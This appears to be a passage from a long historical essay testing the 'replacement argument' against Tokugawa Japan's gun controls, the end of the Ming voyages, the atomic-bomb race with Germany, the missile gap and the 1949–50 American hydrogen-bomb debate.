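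The samurai did not give up guns either. Between 1608 and 1621, eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls on the subject, and Lauro's *Displaying authority* (2012) describes the use of guns in the shoguns' parades and ceremonies. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, at least one lord, that of Sendai, broke the rules by secretly sending craftsmen to learn gunmaking and setting up a hidden works that ran until the nineteenth century.

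Japan did give up war with guns, most large-scale gunmaking and nearly all improvement of the weapon. Flintlocks, which unlike matchlocks need no burning cord, had reached Japan by 1643, but they remained diplomatic gifts and objects of study. The matchlock was still the standard Japanese gun two hundred years later.

Historians also disagree about the cause. lupusyonderboy quotes Conrad Totman's review of Perrin, which says that "Guns went out of style because war ended," and Peter Lorge, who similarly thought peace had made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant. Alexander Astroth sides with Perrin on one point, arguing that the shoguns deliberately ended manufacturing and innovation. The two explanations are hard to separate because the shoguns kept the peace partly by controlling guns.

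If Totman is right, we can learn little about restraint from the case, since a weapon that nobody needs is easy to stop making. If Astroth is right, the shoguns were disarming other people. They kept their own guns, and lupusyonderboy notes that thousands of old matchlocks were still in storehouses when the next government took over. In neither version does a ruler leave a weapon to a rival he feared, which is the choice the replacement argument is about. The closest parallel is a ban that many rival lords had to obey. It held for more than two centuries despite cheating, because one of them was strong enough to inspect and punish the rest.

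### What China stopped

The Ming emperor Yongle sent the first of seven expeditions in 1405, under the court eunuch and admiral Zheng He. That first fleet had about 27,800 men and 255 ships. The early voyages went as far as India, and later ones reached the Persian Gulf, Arabia and East Africa.

Historians still argue about the fleets' purpose and the size of the ships, but much of the work was diplomatic. The fleets carried letters and silk to foreign kings and brought back envoys with tribute. They also used force, destroying a pirate fleet in Sumatra and capturing a king in Ceylon. The voyages seem to have been meant to make foreign rulers acknowledge the emperor. Trade came with this, but there was no plan to conquer colonies.

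The fleets took a great deal of timber and labour. Court records show orders for at least 2,868 ships from 1403 to 1419, though not necessarily all for the voyages. Eunuchs commanded the fleets and depended on the emperor's favour, and the civil officials who competed with them for influence opposed the expeditions. Local elites, whose private trade suffered when the state controlled commerce, opposed them too. Yongle died in 1424, after six voyages. His grandson sent one more, which returned in 1433. The officials then prevailed, and no later emperor revived the programme.

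The restrictions on private seafaring began before the voyages. In 1371, 34 years before Zheng He first sailed, the first Ming emperor limited foreign trade to official tribute missions while he was dealing with pirates and rebels. The rules later became very strict on paper. Michael Bosworth writes in *What if the eunuchs won?* that less than a century after the voyages, it was a crime to leave China in a ship with more than one mast.

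After China stopped sending out a long-range state navy, its merchants kept going to sea, even though private overseas trade was illegal. Smugglers turned Yuegang, a harbour in the south-eastern province of Fujian, into a thriving port. From the 1540s to 1567, raiders did enormous damage along the coast. Officials called them Japanese pirates, but most were Chinese. In 1567 the court gave up and legalised private overseas trade from Yuegang, which became the Chinese end of the galleon route across the Pacific.

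### One emperor or many princes

Jared Diamond, who wrote *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, used both cases in a 1999 talk to explain why some societies can drop a useful technology and others cannot. He argued that every society has fads in which it takes up something useless or abandons something useful. Its neighbours normally correct the mistake. When a prince in the middle of Europe banned guns, either the prince next door conquered him, or he saw his mistake and bought guns from that neighbour. Japan was isolated, so it had no neighbour to threaten it or sell it guns again.

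China was much larger, but Diamond thought its unity had the same effect, because one emperor's decision closed all its shipyards. Columbus could try one European court after another and, by Diamond's count, found a sponsor on his seventh attempt. After he returned, eleven European countries joined the competition for colonies.

Diamond attributed the difference to geography. Europe's peninsulas, islands and mountain ranges helped to create separate states, whereas China had a smooth coastline and two great rivers that canals soon joined. Allan Dafoe's claim that military competition forces technologies on societies therefore holds only if the competitor is close enough to threaten them.

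Some of Diamond's facts are wrong. He said Japan had no guns left when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived, and he dated the arrival to the 1840s instead of 1853. He also blamed the end of the Chinese voyages on a new emperor in 1432, but the emperor then had reigned since 1425 and had sent the last fleet himself. These mistakes make individual rulers seem more powerful than they were. Chinese emperors could stop paying for a navy but could not keep Fujian's sailors ashore, and Japan's shoguns never removed the guns from the villages.

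Japan was also less isolated than it would have to be for the argument to hold. It had invaded Korea in the 1590s. *The Rise and Fall of the Suetsugu Maritime Dynasty of Tokugawa Japan* (Romans, 2022) describes seventeenth-century East Asia as a system of several states, in which Japan and China's Qing dynasty, the Ming's successor, were strong enough to treat the Dutch as vassals. So Japan had armed foreigners nearby, but none who could defeat it. Much of its later isolation was the shoguns' own policy. Geography had not kept Japan united either. Guns spread there because the lords were competing with each other, and the competition ended when one of them won.

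India is a problem for the theory too. Diamond considered it more fragmented than Europe but less inventive, and concluded that an intermediate degree of fragmentation works best. That version of the theory can fit almost any result unless someone can say in advance how much fragmentation is too much.

The Japanese case still partly supports Diamond's mechanism. Lords adopted the gun quickly while fighting each other and stopped improving it when the fighting ended. But the two cases better support the claim that rivalry affects how fast states improve weapons than the claim that states without rivals give them up.

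### When the cost came

| Question | Japan's guns | China's ocean fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone else build it? | Yes, Europeans already had guns and kept improving them | Yes, the Portuguese entered the Indian Ocean in 1488 |
| How much later? | No delay | 55 years after the last Chinese voyage |
| Did one side's work speed the other's? | Japan copied Portuguese guns in about two years, but its own gunmaking did not drive Europe's | Probably not, since Portugal reached Asia by its own route around Africa |
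| What did coming second cost? | Little until 1853, then a great deal | A tributary port in 1511, and defeat at sea in 1839–42 |

Falling behind in weapons did Japan little harm from the end of the Shimabara uprising in 1638 until 1853, 215 years later. The scholar Aizawa Seishisai had urged the country to adopt foreign weapons in 1825, and Sakuma Shōzan had reported in 1842 that Edo's coastal defences were poor. By then the shogunate was too short of money to rearm, so it had to let the lords arm themselves, which put its own rule at risk.

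Perry's warships arrived in July 1853, and Japan signed a treaty with the United States the next year. In 1858 it accepted further treaties that exempted foreigners from its courts and limited its tariffs. The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū, old enemies of the ruling Tokugawa family, led the revolt that overthrew the shogunate in 1868. The new government copied Western weapons and industry so fast that Japan defeated Russia in the war of 1904–05. Coming second hurt the country badly but not permanently, and it ended the Tokugawa family's rule.

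China's first loss came in 1511, 78 years after Zheng He's last voyage, when the Portuguese took Malacca, a port on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. Malacca had sent tribute to the Ming, so its fall hurt an ally and weakened Chinese influence, but it did not threaten China itself. Coastal raids a few decades later did far more damage. The ban on private trade was much of the cause, and the raids died down by 1567, the year the court lifted it. Britain won the Opium War of 1839–42 about four centuries after Zheng He's last voyage.

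Keeping the old fleets would not have prevented that defeat. The forum post *Why did Europe conquer the world?* attributes Britain's military advantage to the Industrial Revolution, which gave it the best guns and ships. Wooden junks of Zheng He's design would have been little use against them. China would have had to keep improving its navy for four hundred years, and for most of that time no rival at sea gave it much reason to do so.

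Qing China had never given up guns and still lost the same war, which makes it harder to blame Japan's weakness on its gun controls. Even with ten times as many matchlocks, Japan would still have faced steamships in 1853. The controls did some harm by leaving the country with few gunsmiths, none of them used to making new designs, but an industrial gap would have existed without them.

To prepare for an enemy who would not arrive for almost 250 years, a shogun in 1607 would have had to accept a real risk of another civil war. The emperor who let the fleets lapse faced a similar choice, since keeping them would have used taxes and timber to guard against a danger nobody could yet see. Others did build what Japan and China had stopped building, as the replacement argument predicts, but for several generations it hardly mattered who they were. A European prince with an armed neighbour could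 not have waited nearly as long.

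## The race with Germany for the atomic bomb, and the missile gap

Jared Diamond's European prince could easily find out whether the prince next door had guns. American officials had much less information when they decided to build the atomic bomb in the early 1940s and a large force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the late 1950s. Both times they believed that a totalitarian enemy was ahead, but the enemy was doing far less than they feared.

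Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that both programmes were based on a mistake and mainly sped up a danger. He calls them sprints because of their cost, which for the bomb project alone reached 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. If he is right, the replacement argument's first premise, that some rival is able and willing to build, was false in both cases, even though highly capable people were sure it was true.

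### What the Allies feared and what Germany did

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In December 1938, experiments by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany led to the discovery that uranium atoms can split. According to The New York Review of Books, this discovery and evidence about German heavy water, a material for reactors, were among the good reasons Allied scientists had to think Germany was ahead. In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt urging an American programme.

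Little came of the letter for two years. Roosevelt approved serious work in October 1941, after a visiting scientist promised that Britain would share its research, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942. American fear of a German bomb peaked that summer. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned in June that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his Nuclear Secrecy blog that Compton had seen no intelligence about German work. Compton assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew, and his conclusion also suited his wish to speed up his own project.

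In the same month, Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, gave up on the bomb and backed the V-2 rocket. By Belfield's account, Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Research on reactors went on, but the whole wartime uranium project cost about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2.

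Germany held back for practical reasons and partly because its experts thought nobody else would succeed either. They were wrong, since the United States had a bomb three years later. Losing the race did not harm Germany, because it had surrendered two months before the first American test.

Historians still argue about how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks they worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, reply that the scientists never properly understood how a bomb would work, and that it is wrong to say a German bomb programme failed because Germany never started one. Both sides agree that the Nazi state made no industrial effort to build a bomb.

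Whether Germany could have built a bomb matters more for judging the fear of 1939. Popp and colleagues estimated this from the costs, workforce and timetable of the Manhattan Project. A uranium bomb, which took two-thirds of that project's money and labour, was out of Germany's reach. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 if Germany had begun a coordinated, aggressive programme by about mid-1940, though even then they give it only a minor chance. Szilard was therefore afraid of something unlikely but possible. By the time Compton wrote his memo, it was too late for Germany to start, but nobody in Chicago could have known that.

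Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start. A reader of his essay argued more strongly that scepticism isn't obviously the right response to great uncertainty when one possible outcome is Hitler alone with the bomb. In the accounting set out earlier, even a small replacement probability can justify building if the potential loss is large enough. But that probability fell a long way over the next two years, and the calculation has to change with it.

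### Why the work continued

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no significant progress. Its officers could follow Heisenberg's movements all too easily, and they saw no sign of factories on the necessary scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while reports persisted that the enemy had enough raw material. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race to them in the past tense.

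The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to seize German laboratories, papers and scientists. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the following spring. Wellerstein sees no single moment when the Allies "knew", and he thinks the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, who could use the possibility of a German bomb to justify almost anything.

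Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the American bomb project to deter Hitler from using a bomb of his own. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. He stayed, unhappily, because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut (his account is quoted in Underwood 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*). When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving.

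*Rotblat Account*, an extract from the article Rotblat wrote about this four decades later, lists the reasons other scientists gave him for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory worked, which they wanted to settle before debating how anyone should use it. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists were a minority even when taken together, and that most of his colleagues were content to let someone else decide. His ranking of the reasons is only an impression from conversations.

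Japan had no serious bomb programme, so the replacement argument gave no reason to build one against it. The argument for continuing was now about ending the war, and people can judge it on its merits without treating the decision to continue as a misjudgement about a race. Vannevar Bush, a senior administrator of the project, had told Roosevelt as early as June 1943 that the emphasis would shift if the target were Japan rather than Germany. Few of the people working on the bomb had an occasion to reconsider whether to continue. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), many of the scientists came to fear a post-war arms race as their fear of Germany faded. In July 1945 seventy of them signed a petition by Szilard to restrict the bomb's use, but it never reached President Truman.

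### The Soviet bomb and the spies

Belfield thinks the bomb might have arrived about a decade later without the sprint. If it had come after Stalin's death in March 1953, he suggests, governments might have had a much better chance of agreeing on international controls. That depends largely on whether the Soviet Union would have built a bomb anyway.

The Soviet Union had the scientists to build a bomb. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, describes Soviet nuclear physics before the German invasion as outstanding. But Stalin and his ministers, though well informed about the Manhattan Project, felt no urgency even when the Americans were about to test, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of the historian David Holloway's work. The American use of the bomb changed that, and the Soviet project became the first national priority.

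It also gave that rival a design. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, could not tell his scientists about the spies, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars and let them do the work independently. The most useful spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who passed on a detailed description of Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. According to the Atomic Archive's page *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949 with a yield of about 22 kilotons, was a near copy of Fat Man.

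Estimates of the time this saved are fairly modest. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Nuclear Museum estimates that Soviet spying as a whole saved six months to two years. On those figures, without spies, Soviet scientists would have tested a bomb between early 1950 and the summer of 1951. According to a CIA history, American intelligence had forecast in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, so espionage could account for most of the surprise.

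Belfield writes that the Soviets caught up in four years only because of immense espionage. That seems too strong if they would otherwise have taken five or six. An anonymous article on the website Weapons and Warfare says that in 1951 the Soviets tested a much improved bomb, half as heavy as the Nagasaki design and twice as powerful, which they could hardly have done if they only knew how to copy. The same article argues that the real secret was whether such a weapon could exist, and that the explosions in New Mexico and Japan revealed this to everyone. Better security at Los Alamos would have protected only the design.

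The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, since it had the physicists and a powerful enemy. But Hiroshima made the Soviet program a priority and Fuchs's espionage sped it up, which supports Belfield's claim that the American sprint hastened its rival's. His estimate of a decade is still a guess. It assumes that no government would have paid for a bomb in the first years of the Cold War, although British work had already helped persuade the Americans that one was feasible. Belfield also blames the failure of early control proposals on American lack of interest as well as Stalin's distrust, and waiting until Stalin died in 1953 would not have made the Americans more interested. The Soviet test in 1949 immediately led officials in Washington to argue over whether to build the hydrogen bomb.

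### Counting Soviet missiles

The Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. In December, American intelligence agencies concluded in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. They expected the Soviet Union to have its first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, a hundred about a year after that, and five hundred two or three years after the first ten. A force of that size might destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back.

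In February 1960 the agencies approved a lower forecast, and the Air Force dissented with higher figures for the later years. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the CIA, set both beside the number of launchers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
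| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Some of the evidence already pointed to a smaller force. By August 1959 the Soviets had carried out 25 test flights, fewer than the 30 to 40 a panel of experts had expected. Analysts calculated that a force of several hundred missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, but they could not find those workers. In April 1960 a working group that had checked about 95 suspected launch sites confirmed only one, the test range. The Air Force replied that the searchers were missing the evidence, which is close to what Groves had said about Germany. This was plausible, because American spy planes had never covered large parts of the Soviet Union.

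The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made matters worse in February 1959 by boasting that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. American analysts accepted the claim as fact. Khrushchev had actually held back, but because he hid this, he got no credit for restraint and gave the United States a reason to build. Some Americans also stood to gain from the alarm. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the estimate of August 1960 supported the short-term interests of the armed services. The Air Force predicted 700 Soviet missiles for mid-1963, while the Army and Navy predicted 200.

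The first usable film from a Corona spy satellite came back that same month. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. The agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers in June. In September they cut this to between 10 and 25, in an estimate the U.S. State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still estimated about 50.

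Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, spent those years as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, working on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack. He did not join RAND's generous pension plan because, in his late twenties, he did not expect to live to collect it. In his memoir, which Belfield quotes at length, he says of the race that "This apprehension was based on illusion." He recalls learning in 1961 that the Soviets had four ICBMs while the Americans had about forty. Belfield dates the figure of four to the June estimate, but the agencies still put the number at 50 to 100 then and arrived at four only later. Officials in 1961 therefore had weaker grounds for calling off the race than Ellsberg's account implies.

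Ellsberg concluded that Khrushchev did not want to conquer the world, because if he had, he would have built hundreds of missiles in the only years when they could have disarmed the United States. The September estimate offers a more practical explanation. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in numbers, partly because its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders chose to build only a few and work on a better one. The agencies still thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred. The Soviets also had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. By October 1963 they had 105 to 120 ICBM launchers in operation, according to another estimate released by the U.S. State Department. Belfield's statement that they decided against a build-up in 1958 is therefore too simple, since they only delayed it by about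 four years. Even so, four ICBMs could not have disarmed the United States, and American planners had more time than they thought.

### The American build-up

Belfield estimates that fear of a missile gap brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years. His timeline makes this doubtful for development, because it shows that the United States was already testing an ICBM in June 1957. That test failed, but it came two months before the first Soviet success and five months before the Gaither Report, in which outside experts raised the alarm about a gap. Fear may well have led the United States to deploy more missiles sooner, but it is hard to say how many more.

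The correction did not stop the build-up. Belfield notes that the United States did not slow its ICBM programme between 1960 and 1962. When a reporter asked President Kennedy in October 1961 whether the country had done enough to show its resolve over Berlin, he listed what it had added to its forces since January, according to a second article on Weapons and Warfare. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state stops if it has proof that the other side has held back. American leaders got something close to that proof and kept building. Either their situation was not a stag hunt, or the programme no longer depended on the fear that had started it, as with the atomic bomb after Germany dropped out.

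Belfield also suggests that the way Washington revealed there was no missile gap did harm. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, gave a speech signalling that the Americans knew this. Nine days later the Soviets exploded the largest bomb ever tested, and Belfield thinks the humiliation may have helped to bring on the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The bomb is poor evidence that the speech did harm, because it would have taken longer than nine days to design and build. A link to the Cuban crisis is possible, but it depends on how Khrushchev interpreted the speech.

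Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he had picked two cases that fit his argument. He replied that he meant them as a cautionary tale and made no claim about how often governments race without a real competitor. Another case he mentions, the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, would have strengthened his argument. American estimates ran to hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, but the Soviets built only 93 of the model in question. He also acknowledges that governments have sometimes underestimated their rivals. Someone who always discounted warnings like these would have been wrong about the Soviet atomic bomb in 1949, though right about Soviet missiles in 1960.

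## The American debate over the hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended a four-year American monopoly. Some of President Truman's advisers wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which could be up to a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb, while others wanted him to announce that the United States would not build one. Both sides had to predict what the Soviet Union would do if the United States held back, and most of what they wrote is now public.

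A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms of uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen bomb also fuses light atoms, usually forms of hydrogen such as deuterium. Fusion needs such extreme heat and pressure that only a fission bomb can start it. Adding more deuterium, which is cheap, can make the explosion larger, so the weapon's power has no natural upper limit. In 1949 nobody knew how to make one work. The physicist Edward Teller, who had promoted the idea since 1942, wanted to use a fission bomb to heat part of a mass of liquid deuterium and let the reaction spread through the rest, a design known as the Super.

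### The committee's advice

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue the Super. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, chaired the group. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but nobody present favoured making one. Herbert York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, cites that forecast to rebut the charge that Oppenheimer exaggerated the technical problems to support a moral objection. York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, also notes that the committee supported other work on nuclear weapons. It recommended expanding production of fissionable material, making more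 weapons for battlefield use and testing "boosted" fission bombs, which use a little fusion to make the fission more efficient.

Six members, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex that said the United States should never build the Super. They thought it might become a "weapon of genocide", because its only purpose was to devastate a vast area. They wrote that the Russians were not certain to have one within a decade. They also argued that American work would not deter the Russians from building it, and that if the Russians used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The six were therefore prepared to accept that someone else might build it, but they disputed that coming second would do the United States much harm.

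Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." They wanted Truman to say that starting such a programme was wrong, and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the bomb. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. The committee had already explained that only a full explosion could show whether a design worked, so a country that broke the pledge could do calculations in secret but would eventually have to test the bomb. The majority favoured unilateral restraint through an unconditional American commitment, while Fermi and Rabi wanted countries to coordinate their restraint.

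### The case for building

In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949), chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent Truman the views of its five commissioners. All five agreed that the Russians knew the basic ideas and could probably build the bomb about as fast as the United States. They also agreed that it had no apparent peaceful use, that building it would intensify the arms race, and that by 1956 it might not add much to the area American bombs could destroy. Lilienthal and two others opposed going ahead. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss disagreed, and Dean argued that a public renunciation would grant the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly." But both men wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and begin work only if that failed or looked hopeless.

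Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) made the replacement argument, writing that an American decision not to develop the weapon "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere." They considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not. They cited information suggesting that the weapon might be within Soviet capability, but no Soviet programme to build it.

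Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb could easily leave the Soviet government as the only one with it. He thought the bomb was probably feasible, perhaps in about two years. He wrote that the Russians knew the principle, had shown they were competent enough to build the bomb, and might have started years earlier and be well along. He also thought a "government of atheists" was unlikely to be dissuaded on moral grounds.

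Strauss inferred a Soviet programme from what Soviet scientists could do, much as Arthur Compton had inferred a German one in 1942. Unlike Germany in 1942, the Soviet Union had just exploded an atomic bomb, so it clearly had the industry as well as the physicists.

Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners who opposed the bomb, thought a decision not to build it would be easier to reverse than a full-speed programme. Strauss disagreed, fearing that if the United States renounced the bomb and later began work on it, Soviet leaders might take the change as a sign of hostile intent, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. His objection is much stronger against a public promise than against quietly leaving the project at a low priority, although the commissioners doubted that they could keep such a decision secret.

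### Truman's decision and the tests

On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). In a more limited order to Lilienthal that day, he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, and to agree with the Department of Defense on the scale and pace of the work (Truman, 1950).

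According to *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990), the all-out programme came about six weeks later. By then the British had exposed Klaus Fuchs, who had spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the Super in April 1946, so it looked as if the Soviets might have a head start.

What he heard there would have led them to a dead end if they had relied on it. Within months of Truman's decision, calculations showed that the Super would need far too much tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, to ignite, and that the reaction would probably die out anyway. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a secret 1952 history that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong. He later said that scientists could have done the calculations before Truman decided. Fearing a Soviet lead, the United States had committed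 itself to a design that nobody had properly checked.

Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach, now called the Teller–Ulam design. In this two-stage design, a fission bomb goes off first, and its radiation compresses a separate container of fusion fuel. York describes the tests that followed, as does *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017). A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, or 1,000 kilotons.

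| Date | Country | Device | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first two-stage device | More than 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Sloika ("layer cake"), a single-stage bomb | 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a two-stage design suitable for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37, a two-stage bomb | 1.6 megatons |

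Mike weighed about 80 tons and was no use as a weapon, but an aircraft could carry the bomb the Soviets tested in August 1953, so the Soviets seemed to some Americans to be ahead. A panel led by Bethe studied the fallout and concluded that the Soviet device was a boosted fission bomb, which would be hard to make more powerful.

American experts have often said that the Soviet device tested in August 1953 was not a "true" hydrogen bomb, partly because only about 20% of its energy came from fusion. Wellerstein and Geist point out that the same was true of Mike. But designers could scale up Mike's design almost indefinitely, which they could not do with the Soviet one. By that standard, the Soviet Union was three years behind, or about 21 months if the count starts with Bravo.

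### If the United States had waited

York asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had ignored his example. He assumed the United States would still have improved its fission bombs and the Soviets would still have tested their single-stage bomb in August 1953. American scientists would have known at once that it used some fusion, and York was sure the government would then have ordered a crash programme.

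If that programme had taken as long as the real one, an American two-stage bomb would have been ready in April 1956. York thought it would probably have come sooner, perhaps as early as September 1955, because computers had improved greatly since 1950 and the boosted-bomb tests would have taught scientists more about fusion. Waiting for evidence of a Soviet bomb would have delayed the American one by roughly three years.

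| | First American two-stage bomb | First Soviet two-stage bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's "most probable" alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's "worst plausible" alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

York considered the later Soviet date more likely because, without the Mike test, Soviet scientists would not have known that a much better design was possible and would have had no fallout from it to study. Even in his worst case, the Soviet lead would have been no more than about five months. A country usually takes several years after a first test to build a large number of weapons, and the United States had more weapons factories. It also had a larger stockpile, with about 3,000 nuclear weapons in 1955 to the Soviet Union's 200. For the few targets that needed something bigger, York pointed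 to a 500-kiloton fission bomb that the United States tested in November 1952, which was more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953.

York also saw a possible benefit in waiting. By the time anyone discovered the two-stage design, Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev might have been in power, and both were more interested in arms control than their predecessors. He put the chance of an agreement at much less than even but thought that chance was worth a small risk. In the preface to *The Advisors* (1976), quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), he wrote that American policies had made the arms race substantially faster than national security required.

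His reassurance depends partly on the Soviets giving a warning. If their first test involving fusion had been the two-stage bomb of November 1955, an American programme that began then and took as long as the real one would not have succeeded until the second half of 1958. This was unlikely, because the two-stage bomb seems to have developed out of the earlier bomb, but nobody in Washington could have known that in 1950.

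Soviet records released since York wrote also show that he was wrong to assume the Soviets needed a conceptual breakthrough to get past a few hundred kilotons. After August 1953, Soviet designers worked on a larger single-stage bomb, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. According to Wellerstein and Geist, it was ready for testing by August 1955, and the Soviets abandoned it only because the two-stage bomb was better. Even in York's "most probable" world, then, they might have had a bomb more than three times as powerful as America's largest before the United States had a hydrogen bomb. It would have been very expensive and the Soviets would have had few of them, so it would hardly have cancelled out the American advantage in numbers.

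### Would the Soviets have held back too?

Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design both Soviet bombs and later became a dissident, had no doubt that the Soviet Union would have pressed on with the hydrogen bomb even if the United States had held back. He thought American academics had been unfair to Teller. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes him as saying that any American renunciation would have looked like "a clever feint" or "the manifestation of stupidity." In both cases, he believed, the Soviets would have avoided the trap and taken advantage of the mistake.

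Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside, and as a dissident he had little reason to defend Stalin. But he was a young physicist at the time and was not present for Stalin's decisions. He also never felt guilty about his work on the bomb, and he thought the balance of nuclear terror might have helped to prevent a third world war. Someone with those views may be inclined to believe the work was unavoidable.

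The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme began before the American decision, so it did not start as a response to it. In June 1948 the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Sakharov, joined a study of whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. That was 19 months before Truman's announcement and more than a year before the Soviets tested a fission bomb. York says both countries made the hydrogen bomb a high priority at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950.

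David Holloway, who told the Nuclear Museum that he had interviewed Sakharov and other leading Soviet weapons scientists, found that Stalin gave the fission bomb priority only after the Americans had used theirs. This gives York's view some support, since it might mean that Stalin needed a demonstration before he would spend heavily. However, by 1948 the Soviet government was already funding research on a hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet built. A feasibility study is much cheaper than a weapons programme, and Germany had supported uranium research throughout the war without trying to build a bomb. It is very likely that Stalin would have continued the research, and only somewhat less likely that he would have built the weapon.

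### What the fallout gave away

Mike may also have helped the Soviets directly. Hirsch and Mathews argued that its fallout contained a clue to the two-stage design. Some of the heavy atoms in the debris could have formed only where neutrons were packed extraordinarily close together, which meant something had compressed the fuel far more than ordinary explosives could. Bethe told them that a competent group could have worked this out. He thought the Soviets would then have needed about three years to build their own bomb.

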